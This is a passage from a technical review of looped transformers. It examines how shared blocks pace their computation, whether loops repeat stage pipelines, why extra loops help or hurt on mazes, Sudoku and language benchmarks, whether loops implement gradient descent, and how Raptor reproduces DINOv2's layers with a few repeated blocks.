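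A language task showed the same trade-off. The experimenters fine-tuned two copies of Ouro to delete pairs of neighbouring opposites, such as "near far", from a string of 24 words and to name the pair removed at a given step. One copy learned to name one deletion after each of four loops. The other was trained only on the final answer. By the third loop, it correctly answered 255 of 256 requests for up to four deletions, so it must have made more than one deletion in some loops. With a steering map, it correctly answered 98.0% of requests for five to eight deletions, compared with 7.8% for the stepwise copy.

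Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, found a simple rule for the pace in another kind of task. Their models read a sequence of rearrangements of a few objects. At each position in the sequence, the model has to output the combined effect of every rearrangement up to that point. The correct answers filled in from left to right, at a nearly constant number of positions per loop. If $n$ is the length of the training sequences and $T$ is the number of loops in training, that speed was

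$$v \approx \frac{n}{T}$$

For rearrangements of four objects, the models moved 0.51 positions per loop when they had twice as many loops as positions, 1.00 when they had equal numbers of each, and 4.00 when they had a quarter as many loops. They learned to move just fast enough to cover every position in the loops available. When Zhang and colleagues gave trained models a new number of loops and trained them further, models that had moved one position per loop sped up to 2.4, and models that had moved 2.4 slowed to 1.2.

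The rule doesn't always hold. Models that only had to output whether the number of ones so far was odd or even never advanced less than one position per loop, however many loops they had. This may be because combining two bits is so easy that spreading the work over more loops wouldn't simplify it.

To check that the moving boundary was part of the computation, Zhang and colleagues replaced the state at one position partway through a run. Answers already computed at later positions did not change, but later positions without an answer yet ended up with wrong ones. The line between these two groups of positions moved at the measured speed.

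Each of these loops does the same job, unlike the loops in the graph models, which follow mixed schedules. One possible reason is that the loss covered the answer at every position, so every partial result had to be right by the end. The graph models had to produce only one node and could compute it in any way.

Zhang and colleagues argue that sharing weights also affects which method a model learns. Earlier work found that ordinary transformers solve such problems by combining neighbouring pieces in parallel, which takes far fewer steps than moving along the sequence. If looped models tend towards a different method, we may learn little from their loops about what an ordinary stack does on the same task.

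The loop-specific adapters in *How to Loop Your Transformer* helped, which suggests that a model may benefit from more variety between loops than the changing incoming state provides.

### Why late loops look alike

Similarity between loops can also be uninformative. Once the state has settled, each loop has to repeat the one before, including its response to a small disturbance. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is true whatever happened before the state settled. A model could finish its computation in three loops, using a different operation in each, and then look repetitive for the next twenty.

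One study trained 64 small models whose accuracy on sequences longer than those in training ranged from 0 to 100%. In the 50 models that solved enough problems to test, skipping one loop never made a model fail a problem it had otherwise solved. Measures of similarity between successive loops didn't distinguish the models that handled longer sequences from those that didn't. It is more useful to measure the first loop after which the answer at each position stops changing, because that depends on what happened before the model settled.

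Olszowiec and colleagues compared how much each attention head's behaviour changes between loops with how much heads differ from one another. About half of the change was common to all heads. In the loops where heads changed most, the amount of change correlated with the size of the state's update at 0.91–0.99. A head may therefore keep the same role because its input has stopped changing. Earlier work on looped models that process images did find heads that switch roles between loops.

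### A whole pipeline in every loop

The graph experiments treat a loop as a single unit, but a block with many layers may do several things on each pass. Blayney and Arroyo looked inside the loops of the four language models whose fixed points they studied. They used a description from earlier research that divides an ordinary transformer's layers into three stages: early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers build a representation of the text's meaning, and late layers predict the next token.

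They measured mixing from the attention patterns. If $A_i$ is the set of weights that token $i$ spreads over itself and the tokens before it, and the text has $N$ tokens, then

$$\text{mixing score} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N}\frac{H(A_i)}{\log i}$$

where $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when the weights are even. The score is 0 if every token attends to just one token and 1 if every token attends equally to all those available. A token that divides its attention evenly between two of four available tokens contributes 0.5.

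For the middle stage, Blayney and Arroyo averaged the token vectors at each layer and trained a small linear classifier on the averages to pick the correct answer to ARC-Easy science questions. If the classifier does well, that layer's state contains a usable summary of the question and answer. For the last stage, they used the logit lens to measure how often the state already favoured the right answer.

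The stages recurred in every loop instead of spreading out over the whole run. Each layer in the block soon settled at its own level of mixing. The classifier generally did best in the middle of the block, and the logit lens did better towards the end.

Blayney and Arroyo joined the prelude, one loop and the coda into a single mixing profile and correlated it, layer by layer, with an ordinary model's profile.

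| Looped model | Ordinary model for comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|---:|
| Retrofitted Llama | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.89 |
| Parcae | Parcae trained with one loop | 0.81 |
| Ouro-1.4B | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.47 |
| Huginn | Llama 3.2 1B | −0.24 |

The two highest figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The retrofitted model started as that same Llama, so its score shows that it kept its stages through the conversion, not that looping produces them. The prelude and coda also count in every loop's profile, although they run only once. They make up eight of the 14 layers in the retrofitted Llama's profile and two-thirds of Parcae's. Ouro has no prelude or coda, so its moderate correlation, highest in the first loop at 0.64, is the clearest evidence that a loop can come to resemble a whole ordinary model.

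Ouro was trained to produce a good output after every loop, which may have encouraged stages to form within each loop. Parcae's training may have had the same effect, because its random loop counts sometimes stopped the model after a single loop. Blayney and Arroyo therefore trained small models that always ran four loops, and computed the loss only on the final output. Stages still formed within each loop, whether the block had four, eight or twelve layers. They most closely matched the stages of an ordinary model in designs with a prelude and coda but no input injection. The trained models were only 512 numbers wide, so the result may not carry over to large ones.

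Ouro-2.6B's block began as two copies of the same 24 layers, and each half still resembles a complete Llama. The model therefore runs through roughly the same sequence twice per loop, or eight times over its four loops.

The stages last only as long as the loop is stable. Ouro's stages drifted when the model ran for more than the four loops it was trained with. In the small Parcae models with a fixed carry-over factor, the stages stayed in place for up to 128 loops when the factor was 0.25 but drifted when it was 1.0.

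### Why Huginn is different

Huginn's layers showed no positive match with the ordinary model's. Blayney and Arroyo suspect that Huginn's normalisation is the cause. In many transformers, a few entries of the residual stream grow extremely large, and attention heads in some layers then put most of their weight on the first token, which sharply reduces mixing between tokens. Huginn rescales the residual stream after every attention and feed-forward step, so these large entries can't build up.

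To test this explanation, the feed-forward network that creates the large entries in the retrofitted Llama was switched off. The model's stages then no longer resembled those of an ordinary Llama. This supports the explanation, although removing an early part of a trained model could also disrupt its later layers in other ways. Huginn's block has only four layers, but that is probably not the main reason it didn't develop stages, since one of the small models that did also had a four-layer block.

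In Huginn, the classifier's accuracy rose steeply over about the first ten loops and then levelled off. The useful summary of the text therefore builds up gradually from loop to loop, which is much closer to the original idea of refinement than what happens in Ouro.

### How Ouro undoes its own prediction

Deep supervision makes Ouro's state readable as a prediction at the end of each loop, but the next loop has to start from that state. In the later loops, logit lens accuracy fell over the early layers and rose again towards the end. Blayney and Arroyo conclude that the early layers turn the prediction back into a form that the middle layers can work on. Models with a coda can avoid this step, because the coda converts the state into a prediction only once, after the last loop.

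Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found the same cycle in Ouro-2.6B. At the ends of the loops, the output layer's top-ranked token matched the token the model went on to produce at 64–71% of positions, compared with only 1–7% in the middle of a loop.

Ouro's predictions improve from the end of one loop to the end of the next, but from layer to layer they get worse before they get better. Someone who looked only at the first half of the second loop might conclude that the model was losing its answer.

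### What a layer does to later states

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced for ordinary transformers in 2026, makes it possible to compare the effects of layers directly. It asks how a small change in the state at one layer, $v$, would alter the state at a later layer, $t$. The answer is a matrix, averaged over many texts:

$$J_{v \to t} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right]$$

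This method is normally used to read and edit intermediate states, but two layers that affect later states in the same way should also have similar matrices. Wang and Reid treated each use of a layer as a separate layer and computed the averages from 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each.

The first comparison was between layers at the same distance from the end of a loop. In Huginn, the matrices leading to the end of loop 8 were almost identical to those leading to the end of loop 12, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991. Shifting one set by a single loop reduced the similarity to 0.43. In Ouro, the average similarity was 0.885 for matrices at matching distances, 0.716 for those at different distances, and 0.555 for random pairs.

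When every layer of Ouro was measured against the final output, sharing weights did not make layers more similar. Two uses of the same layer in different loops had an average similarity of 0.676, slightly less than the 0.711 for all pairs of layers. Similarity depended on how close together the layers were in the sequence. It was 0.989 for neighbouring layers, 0.804 for layers 48 apart, and only 0.087 for layers 190 apart.

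The two findings are compatible. Suppose each of eight loops rotates the state by 30 degrees. A change made just before the last loop is rotated by 30 degrees before it reaches the output, while a change made before the first loop is rotated by 240 degrees. Every loop performs the same operation, but a change's effect on the output depends on how many loops remain. The lack of similarity in the second comparison is therefore not evidence that Ouro's loops perform different operations.

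Huginn's near-perfect figure also doesn't establish that its first few loops act like its later ones. Most of its tokens are changing little by the eighth loop, and Zhang and colleagues argue that such matrices must agree once a state has settled. In Ouro, too, the match was closest between the last two loops, at 0.988.

Wang and Reid also tested how far each loop works as a separate unit. For a single text, the effect of two stretches of layers is exactly the product of their separate matrices, but for averages over many texts, this holds only if the effects of the two stretches vary independently from text to text. The similarity between this product and the matrix computed directly across both stretches was 0.94–1.00 at Ouro's loop ends and 0.25–0.84 at Huginn's. Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary 64-layer model, fell between them at 0.69–0.95 when they divided it at layer 24. Each of Ouro's loops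 seems to produce a fairly complete result, probably because the model was trained to give a readable answer at the end of each loop.

### Small steps or repeated passes

Ouro's loops resemble going through a whole rough sketch several times, checking the proportions, then the outlines, then the shading, rather than making many small corrections of the same kind. Both methods improve the sketch iteratively, but they have different implications for an ordinary transformer.

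If a network refines its state through many small steps of one kind, any layer should be able to replace its neighbour. If it repeats a pipeline, similar layers are a whole loop apart, and neighbouring layers may do quite different work. An ordinary transformer goes through its stages only once, so it has no second pass to compare with the first. Ouro's success therefore shows that repeating a complete sequence of operations can be useful, but it doesn't support the claim that neighbouring layers of an ordinary transformer repeat one operation. The separate stages that form inside Ouro's block are, if anything, evidence against that claim.

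The retrofitted Llama is a more promising case because its prelude and coda handle the first and last stages and only middle layers repeat, so its loops do not have to undo a finished prediction. Even so, the six layers of the repeated block keep different levels of mixing. Layers with equal mixing scores could also be doing different things, because the score measures how widely a layer spreads its attention, but not which positions it attends to or how it uses the information it gathers.

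## Does looping longer solve harder problems?

If a shared block performs one step of an iterative procedure, more loops should help on inputs that need many steps and do no harm on inputs that need few. In models that solve puzzles, extra loops often help on harder problems, but the models have usually needed special training or a special design to keep extra loops from doing harm. Language models benefit less from extra loops. Their accuracy tends to level off near the number of loops they ran in training, and in Ouro it then falls as more loops are added.

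Newton's method for finding the square root of a number $a$ behaves as the prediction requires:

$$x \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x + \frac{a}{x}\right)$$

Starting from 1, Newton's method for $\sqrt{a}$ gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142 when $a = 2$. Further steps change almost nothing, because the correction shrinks with the error. When $a = 2{,}000$, the same rule, also starting from 1, needs eight steps to reach 44.72. Running all eight steps on the easier problem wastes time but doesn't make the answer worse.

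A rule that adds 0.1 at every step gets close to the square root of 2 after four steps, at 1.4, but reaches 1.8 after eight. Both rules repeat one operation and improve the answer at each of the first four steps, so they have to be run for longer to tell them apart.

### From small mazes to large ones

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained looped networks on easy problems and tested them on harder ones with more iterations. The networks repeated a block of four convolutional layers, each of which computes a point in an image or string from its neighbours. The three tasks were to mark the shortest path through a maze, find the best move in a chess puzzle, and output, for every position in a string of bits, whether the number of ones so far was odd. For the string 1, 0, 0, 1, the answer is 1, 1, 1, 0.

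After training on 32-bit strings, a looped network with an unrolled depth of 48 layers solved 35% of 40-bit strings, compared with 23% for an ordinary network of the same depth. With more iterations, the looped networks solved over 90% of harder strings. Ordinary networks did far worse, even with 68 layers, the depth of a looped network at 16 iterations. This is evidence against the idea that more iterations help only by letting information travel further along the string, since it travels equally far in the 68-layer network. Networks trained with 20 iterations on 9×9 mazes solved about half of the 13×13 mazes, and over 70% with five more iterations.

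But Schwarzschild and colleagues scored each looped network at the iteration where its confidence was highest. Their results show that a good answer appeared at some point, but not whether it persisted through later iterations.

Looping longer often failed to solve harder problems. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, found that recurrent networks deteriorated when run for far more iterations than in training, a problem they called overthinking. They added input injection and changed the training procedure. They ran the block for a random number of iterations, treated the resulting state as a fresh start, and trained the network to reach the solution within a further random number of iterations. This discouraged the block from learning behaviour tied to a particular iteration, such as the fifth, and required it to learn to repair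 partial solutions that contained errors.

With these changes, networks trained on 32-bit strings handled 512 bits, and networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved mazes as large as 201×201. The states reached fixed points and could stay there for thousands of iterations.

The networks that overthought also shared their weights, so sharing weights was not enough to produce a procedure that stops changing once it reaches the answer. Training the block on states from many stages of the computation helped. A layer in an ordinary transformer gets no such training, because it only receives the output of the layer before it.

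### What limits extrapolation

Recent studies of small transformers show that a model can have enough loops and still fail on longer problems. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which five people each hold a ball of a different colour and swap balls in pairs. The model must name the colour each person holds at the end. Jung and colleagues trained models on 2 to 10 swaps and ran one loop per swap in both training and the main tests. The table shows how often the models got all five colours right on longer sequences.

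| Model | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Looped, one layer | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Ordinary, seven layers | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Looped, four wider layers | 99.4% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary, 12 wider layers | 38.1% | 0.0% |

The one-layer looped model and the seven-layer ordinary model use similar compute on the training problems. On longer problems, the looped model runs more loops, so part of its advantage there comes from extra computation.

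The advantage also depended on how the model received the problem. The models in the table received each swap as a single token, with no explicit information about its position in the sequence. When Jung and colleagues added a standard encoding of absolute position, the one-layer looped model's accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps fell from 90.6% to 18.0%. When they also spelled out each swap as a short sentence, it fell to 0.3%, although the model still solved every test problem of the training length. A looped model can therefore appear to have learned either a general procedure or a memorised one, depending on whether later positions in the input resemble those it saw in training.

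Jung and colleagues also ran one model, with a two-layer block, for more loops than there were swaps. On 20 to 40 swaps, it got 20.0% right with one loop per swap, 29.4% with 1.25 and 24.4% with three, so overthinking was mild. On 40 to 80 swaps, no number of loops helped, and the model named each person's colour correctly about one time in five, the rate expected from guessing.

Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, separated failures caused by too few loops from failures caused by too little capacity. In one task, a looped transformer must decide whether a path leads from one node of a graph to another. Each node can attend only to its neighbours, so information moves at most one edge per loop. Chen trained the model on paths of up to five edges, with five to eight loops. It then solved paths of up to eight edges whenever it had at least one loop per edge, but dropped to guessing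 with one loop fewer. The attention rule forces this sharp boundary, so the boundary is weak evidence of what the block learned. At ten edges, the model was guessing even with 20 loops, while a model twice as wide reached 84%.

Extra loops rarely hurt Chen's models. Each model has a gate that, at the start of training, keeps 88% of the old state on each loop, which favours keeping an answer. On nested true-or-false expressions, the model trained on up to eight levels of nesting, and its accuracy stayed above 90% at 14 levels, even with 24 loops. An ordinary transformer with about six times the parameters did slightly better beyond the training range (97% compared with 95%), so extrapolating to deeper nesting doesn't always require looping. On chains of family relations in shuffled sentences, accuracy fell towards chance by nine links, and running more loops than in training neither helped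 nor hurt.

Training the model to answer after every loop made extrapolation worse. In the wider graph model, giving the average over all loops even a tenth of the weight in the loss reduced accuracy on ten-edge paths from 84% to 50%, which is chance. After a single loop, models trained this way got 65–69% of 12-edge questions right, although the relevant information could have crossed only one edge. They must have relied on other clues, and Chen suggests they used the density of the graph. In the earlier graph walks, the stepwise training target was the node that the walk should have reached by each loop. Chen's models were instead trained to give the final answer before they could have worked it out, which rewards guessing.

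### Tens of thousands of layers

The longest runs are in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026). Their model, InfiLoop, has 7 million parameters and solves very hard Sudoku puzzles by looping a two-layer block. Its training schedule uses 504 layer applications per puzzle. At test time, Li and colleagues ran it for up to 24,960 layer applications, or 12,480 passes through the block.

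InfiLoop solved 86.5% of a sample of puzzles after 936 layer applications, 90.9% after 1,872, 92.4% after 3,744 and 92.7% after 24,960. The last 21,000 or so applications added only 0.3 percentage points. The long run is better evidence that InfiLoop can keep its answers than that further looping solves more puzzles.

InfiLoop keeps them by blending each new output of the block into a running summary:

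$$h_t = h_{t-1} + \gamma_t\,(z_t - h_{t-1})$$

Here $z_t$ is the block's latest output, and $\gamma_t$, between zero and one, is the fraction of the distance to $z_t$ that the state moves. The model computes $\gamma_t$ from a learned score of the output. On average, $\gamma_t$ was about 0.40 while a puzzle remained unsolved, rose to 0.91 on the update that solved it, and then settled at 0.56. Outputs with fewer wrong cells received higher scores, though the score was trained without correctness labels. A version trained without the score solved 84.1% of puzzles after 1,872 layer applications, 6.8 percentage points less than the full model.

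Li and colleagues compared InfiLoop with TRM, an earlier puzzle solver of the same size that passes on only its latest output. One trained copy of TRM peaked at 62.2% after 468 layer applications and fell to 58.1% after 1,872. Of the puzzles that both models had solved, this copy lost about a fifth within 36 further updates, while InfiLoop lost none. But when Li and colleagues retrained TRM with its published recipe, the new copy reached 83.7% at 24,960 layer applications. FPRM, which moves towards a fixed point by damped steps, reached 91.6%. A model can therefore avoid severe overthinking even if it passes on only its latest output rather than a running summary.

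InfiLoop's lead over TRM was largest on the hardest puzzles. After 1,872 layer applications, InfiLoop led by 4 points on puzzles with 52 empty cells and by 23 points on puzzles with 60. Even with a stable loop run for that long, it solved only 59.5% of the puzzles with 60 empty cells.

### Where language models level off

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn with random loop counts that averaged about 32, so its results at up to 32 loops do not test whether it can extrapolate beyond its normal range. They found that performance levelled off at different loop counts for different tasks.

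| Test | Guessing | 1 loop | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SciQ (science facts) | 25% | 47.1% | 84.8% | 91.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25% | 34.9% | 57.2% | 66.1% | 68.4% | 69.9% |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 50% | 49.4% | 55.2% | 55.6% | 57.8% | 59.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 23.6% | 23.3% | 24.9% | 29.2% | 31.4% |

Huginn's accuracy on SciQ had almost levelled off by eight loops, while its accuracy on MMLU was still no better than guessing. On grade-school maths problems, it got nothing right with one loop and 42% right with 32. A version with averaged weights reached 47% at 64 loops, but the gain may come from the averaging rather than the extra loops. The results conflict for HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. Geiping and colleagues say accuracy is near its peak at eight loops, but their table shows it rising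 from 48.7% at 16 loops to 65.2% at 32. The rows of the table may use different scoring rules.

Tests differ in much more than the number of steps they require, so a better comparison keeps the questions the same and changes how much the model has to process. On the harder ARC-Challenge questions, Huginn's performance levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples, after about 20 with one example, and after about 32 with 25 to 50. This fits well with the prediction that the model needs more loops when it has more to process. Human ideas of difficulty predict the number of loops less well. When the model stopped looping once its predictions had settled, questions about moral scenarios took on average 3.5 more loops than high-school mathematics.

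Running Ouro for more than four loops tests extrapolation, because all but the first phase of its training used exactly four. Zhu and colleagues ran it for up to eight. The Thinking models in the table were trained further to write out their reasoning. OlympiadBench consists of competition problems in science and mathematics.

| Model and test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
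| 1.4B, MMLU | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 | 64.5 |
| 2.6B, MMLU | 51.6 | 67.6 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 72.9 | 72.2 |
| 1.4B-Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 66.8 |
| 2.6B-Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 57.6 | 39.3 |

The larger Thinking model lost about half its accuracy on OlympiadBench between the fourth and eighth loops, and on a 2025 mathematics competition it fell from 50.3% to 24.3%. If the extra loops continued a general procedure, they should have helped most on hard problems like these. One possible reason for the drop is that a Thinking model writes a long text before it answers, so a small loss of quality per token gives it many chances to go wrong. That doesn't explain why the smaller Thinking model lost only five points. Zhu and colleagues do report that the models' safety kept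 improving beyond four loops.

Ouro was trained with four loops and gets worse when run for more, just as Logan's small fixed-count model gets worse beyond the number of loops it was trained with. This doesn't rule out that Ouro refines its representation step by step during the first four loops.

### Training for more loops

Training a model with more loops from the start avoids unfamiliar loop counts, but it doesn't guarantee a gain. In a September 2026 study, You and colleagues added Ouro-style or Huginn-style loops to an ordinary model, Qwen3-1.7B, and trained a separate version for each loop count. The Ouro-style versions averaged 37.3% on ten benchmarks with two loops and 36.4% with four. The Huginn-style versions averaged 38.2% with three loops and 38.4% with seven. An unlooped version trained on the same data averaged 37.7%.

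These averages differ only slightly, but predictions for individual tokens change more. In the two-loop Ouro-style model, the second loop improved the prediction for about 26% of tokens, made it worse for 22%, and barely changed the rest. You et al. then built TaH2, a model with input injection that learns to keep looping only on tokens that benefit. Its average rose from 40.6% with at most two loops to 42.5% with at most eight. A version with the same input injection that looped on every token also improved, from 39.4% with two loops to 40.3% with four. Choosing which tokens to loop therefore explains only part of TaH2's advantage over the other looped models, though it saves a good deal of computation.

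LoopCoder-v2 is the clearest case of extra loops ceasing to help early. Yang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter versions from scratch with one, two, three and four loops. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, they scored 43.0%, 64.4%, 27.6% and 22.4%, respectively. The second loop improved the score considerably, but the versions with three and four loops did worse than the version with one.

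This is a different failure from overthinking, because each version ran the number of loops it had trained with. Within the looped versions, the correct next token also kept rising in the model's ranking from loop to loop. Yang and colleagues partly blame LoopCoder's design, which gives each token the state of the token before it. They argue that the resulting mismatch does about the same harm at every loop, while the benefit of looping shrinks. However, they measure the harm as a distance between states and the benefit as a change in predictions. These have different units, so their finding that the harm is 30 to 45 times the benefit doesn't show that a loop is harmful overall. The limit of two loops may apply only to this design.

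### Loops that learn gradient descent

Accuracy curves can show that a loop behaves like an iterative procedure, but they don't identify the procedure. Researchers have come closest to identifying one in linear regression. The prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ that follow a hidden rule $y = w \cdot x$, and the model must predict $y$ for a new $x$. Since $w$ changes from prompt to prompt, the model has to work it out from the examples. Gradient descent does this by repeatedly correcting an estimate of $w$:

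$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - w\cdot x_i)\,x_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs and $\eta$ sets the step size. For the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) with $\eta = 0.2$, starting from an estimate of zero, the next estimates are 1.5, 2.25, 2.625 and so on, approaching 3.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, trained a looped transformer on regression problems using 30 loops. Its solution remained stable when it ran for more loops, and it performed about as well as an ordinary transformer with more parameters. Looped models also learned to fit decision trees and small neural networks from examples in the prompt. These results are consistent with a convergent algorithm, but many regression algorithms converge to the same answer, so performance alone can't show which one the model learned.

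In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved that training converges for a simplified transformer with linear attention and normally distributed inputs. According to a summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), the trained block must then perform one step of gradient descent per loop, with each correction multiplied by a matrix close to $\Sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the inputs' covariance. Multiplying by this inverse makes the error shrink at a similar rate in every direction.

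*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out that the looped model's error in this proof was no lower than a one-layer model can achieve with a single gradient step, so the proof did not show that looping helps. The paper proves that two or more loops do better than one pass in the same setting. If each input has $d$ entries, a number of loops that grows with $\log d$ is enough to make the error very small.

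None of this shows that a language model's loops perform gradient descent. In the regression problem, researchers know what quantity the model should minimise and can write down the correct step, but nobody has specified a corresponding problem for the state to solve when the model processes ordinary text.

It is possible to write a language model's loop in the form of gradient descent, as Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do in *Looped Transformers as Optimizers*. They treat the state $y$ as the thing being optimised and start from a standard update with step size $\eta$ and decay $\lambda$. In the simplest case it is

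$$y_{r+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,y_r - \eta f'(y_r)$$

where $f'$ is the gradient of some objective. Setting $\eta = \lambda = 1$ removes the old state, and defining $f'(y_r)$ as $-G(y_r)$ leaves $y_{r+1} = G(y_r)$, which is Ouro's loop. The same substitution works for any block, trained or random, so the formula is no evidence about what a model has learned. Huang and colleagues use it to design new loops, and some of the changes it suggested did lower the training loss. To find gradient descent in a trained language model, researchers would have to name the objective in advance and then check that each loop reduces it.

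## Can an ordinary transformer be rewritten as a loop?

Researchers have tried two ways of turning a trained transformer into a loop. One is to train a few shared blocks to reproduce the state after every layer of the original. Two such blocks can replace the 12 layers of an image model and keep 96% of its accuracy in classifying photographs. The other is to repeat some of a language model's layers and continue training it. This can improve the model, but usually only after billions more tokens.

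A looped copy that has to match every intermediate state of the original model is better evidence about what the original layers do than a language model that keeps training as a loop. Continued training can change the layers to suit the loop, so that model's success mostly shows what its layers can learn.

### The block-recurrent hypothesis

Jacobs and colleagues started from a pattern in image transformers. For every pair of layers, they measured the cosine similarity between each token's states after those two layers, then arranged the results in a grid. In every model they examined, the grid had a few square patches of high similarity along its diagonal. The layers therefore divide into phases, which are runs of neighbouring layers with similar states.

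Since different functions can produce similar states, they framed a stronger claim, the block-recurrent hypothesis. Let $f_\ell(x)$ be the original network's state after layer $\ell$ for an image $x$. The hypothesis is that a few blocks $B_1, \dots, B_k$, each run several times in a row, can approximate that state at every layer:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert f_\ell(x) - \big(B_k^{(n_k)} \circ \cdots \circ B_1^{(n_1)}\big)(x)\big\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

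Here $B_j^{(n_j)}$ means block $j$ runs $n_j$ times, and the counts add up to $\ell$. For example, a looped copy of a 12-layer network could run one block seven times and then a second block five times. The copy's state after seven runs of the first block and two of the second would have to match the original network's state after layer 9.

The number of blocks must be much smaller than the number of layers, and the copy must use as much computation as the original. Matching every layer rules out a copy in which one powerful block does all the computation and the other passes do nothing. But the definition doesn't set a value for the tolerance $\varepsilon$, and any network satisfies it if $\varepsilon$ is large enough, so it is more useful to measure how small the error becomes with only a few blocks.

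### How Raptor copies a network

Jacobs and colleagues call their copies Raptors. To build one, they first choose where each phase begins and ends. If $S_{pq}$ is the similarity between layers $p$ and $q$, then a phase of $n$ layers from $i$ to $j$ gets the score

$$g(i,j) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{p=i}^{j}\sum_{q=i}^{j} S_{pq}$$

which is the average similarity within it. The best division has the highest total score. Suppose three layers have similarities of 0.9 between the first and second, 0.5 between the second and third, and 0.4 between the first and third. Grouping the first two gives $0.95 + 1 = 1.95$, while grouping the last two gives $1 + 0.75 = 1.75$, so the cut goes before the third layer.

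The main experiment copied a 12-layer version of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. The two-phase version split the layers into 1–7 and 8–12, and the three-phase version split them into 1–7, 8–10 and 11–12. Each phase used one shared block with the same structure as a single DINOv2 layer.

Each block then trains on its own phase in two ways at once. In teacher forcing, it receives the original model's state after one layer and predicts the state after the next. In autoregressive training, it receives its own previous output, so it learns from inputs that contain its own errors. Teacher forcing starts with half the weight in the loss and falls to zero over the first five passes through the training images. Finally, the researchers connect the blocks and train them together on their own outputs.

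Autoregressive training was essential. A three-block Raptor trained only by teacher forcing classified 3.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and adding autoregressive training raised this to 72.7%. Later, training the connected blocks together added another 5.7 percentage points.

Each block in Raptor computes almost, but not exactly, the same function on every pass, as do the shared ResNets with separate normalisation at each step. A small network inside the block takes the number of the layer to be imitated and produces three vectors, which rescale the outputs of attention, the feed-forward network and the whole block. This rescaling added 2.5 points.

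### How good the copy is

Jacobs and colleagues tested the copies by freezing each network and training linear readouts on its final states. The readouts classified ImageNet photographs, labeled the object or surface at each point of a scene (scored by overlap with the correct regions), and estimated how far away each point was (scored by error, so lower is better).

| Network | Classification | Scene labelling | Distance error |
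|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Raptor, two blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Raptor, three blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Raptor, four blocks | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2, small version | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| DINOv2, the version copied | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |

The two-block copy keeps 96% of the original's classification accuracy, and the three-block copy keeps 98%. The copies lose more on the other tasks, which need detail from every part of the image. The two-block copy keeps only 83% of the scene-labelling score, and the four-block copy does worse than the small version of DINOv2 on both tasks. Adding a fourth block hardly helps, so the rest of the gap may come from the training method or from differences within each phase.

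A model can also classify well with fairly inaccurate states. The cosine similarity between Raptor's states and the original model's was mostly above 0.7 across the layers. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.7 differ by more than three-quarters of that length, so Raptor's states match the original's only loosely at its worst layers.

This limits a theoretical result in the same paper. Levin complexity measures a program by its length plus the logarithm of its running time. If a few repeated blocks reproduce a network exactly, the network's Levin complexity is low. A program can store just the blocks and their repetition counts, and it takes no longer to run. The proof assumes this exact match ($\varepsilon = 0$), so it doesn't establish how simple DINOv2 is.

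### Repetition or imitation?

A successful copy could mean that the layers in a phase perform nearly the same operation, or that one flexible block has learned to imitate several different operations. Suppose a two-layer network receives numbers between 0 and 1. The first layer adds 10 and the second multiplies by three. The rule "if the number is below 5, add 10, otherwise multiply by three", run twice, reproduces both layers exactly, even though the original network never repeats an operation. The copy works because the size of the number indicates which layer comes next.

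Raptor's block doesn't even have to infer this from the state, because it receives the layer number directly. But a block the size of one layer is too small to hold the computation of seven unrelated layers. It imitates seven layers moderately well, which suggests that those layers have a good deal in common when they process photographs.

It is less clear how much of this is due to learning. Jacobs and colleagues also copied small untrained image transformers, and Raptor reproduced their states better than those of trained ones. The layers of an untrained network have independent random weights, so they can't have learned a common operation, but their updates may be easy to approximate. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that training produced repetition. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the effect comes partly from the residual architecture and partly from training.

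The failure of teacher forcing is another reason for caution. In the original network, small disturbances to the state tend to shrink in later layers, at least for most tokens. If a shared block closely matched each layer, its small errors should shrink too, and accuracy shouldn't fall to 3.9%. The successful Raptors had to learn to compensate for their own errors, which the original layers don't need to do.

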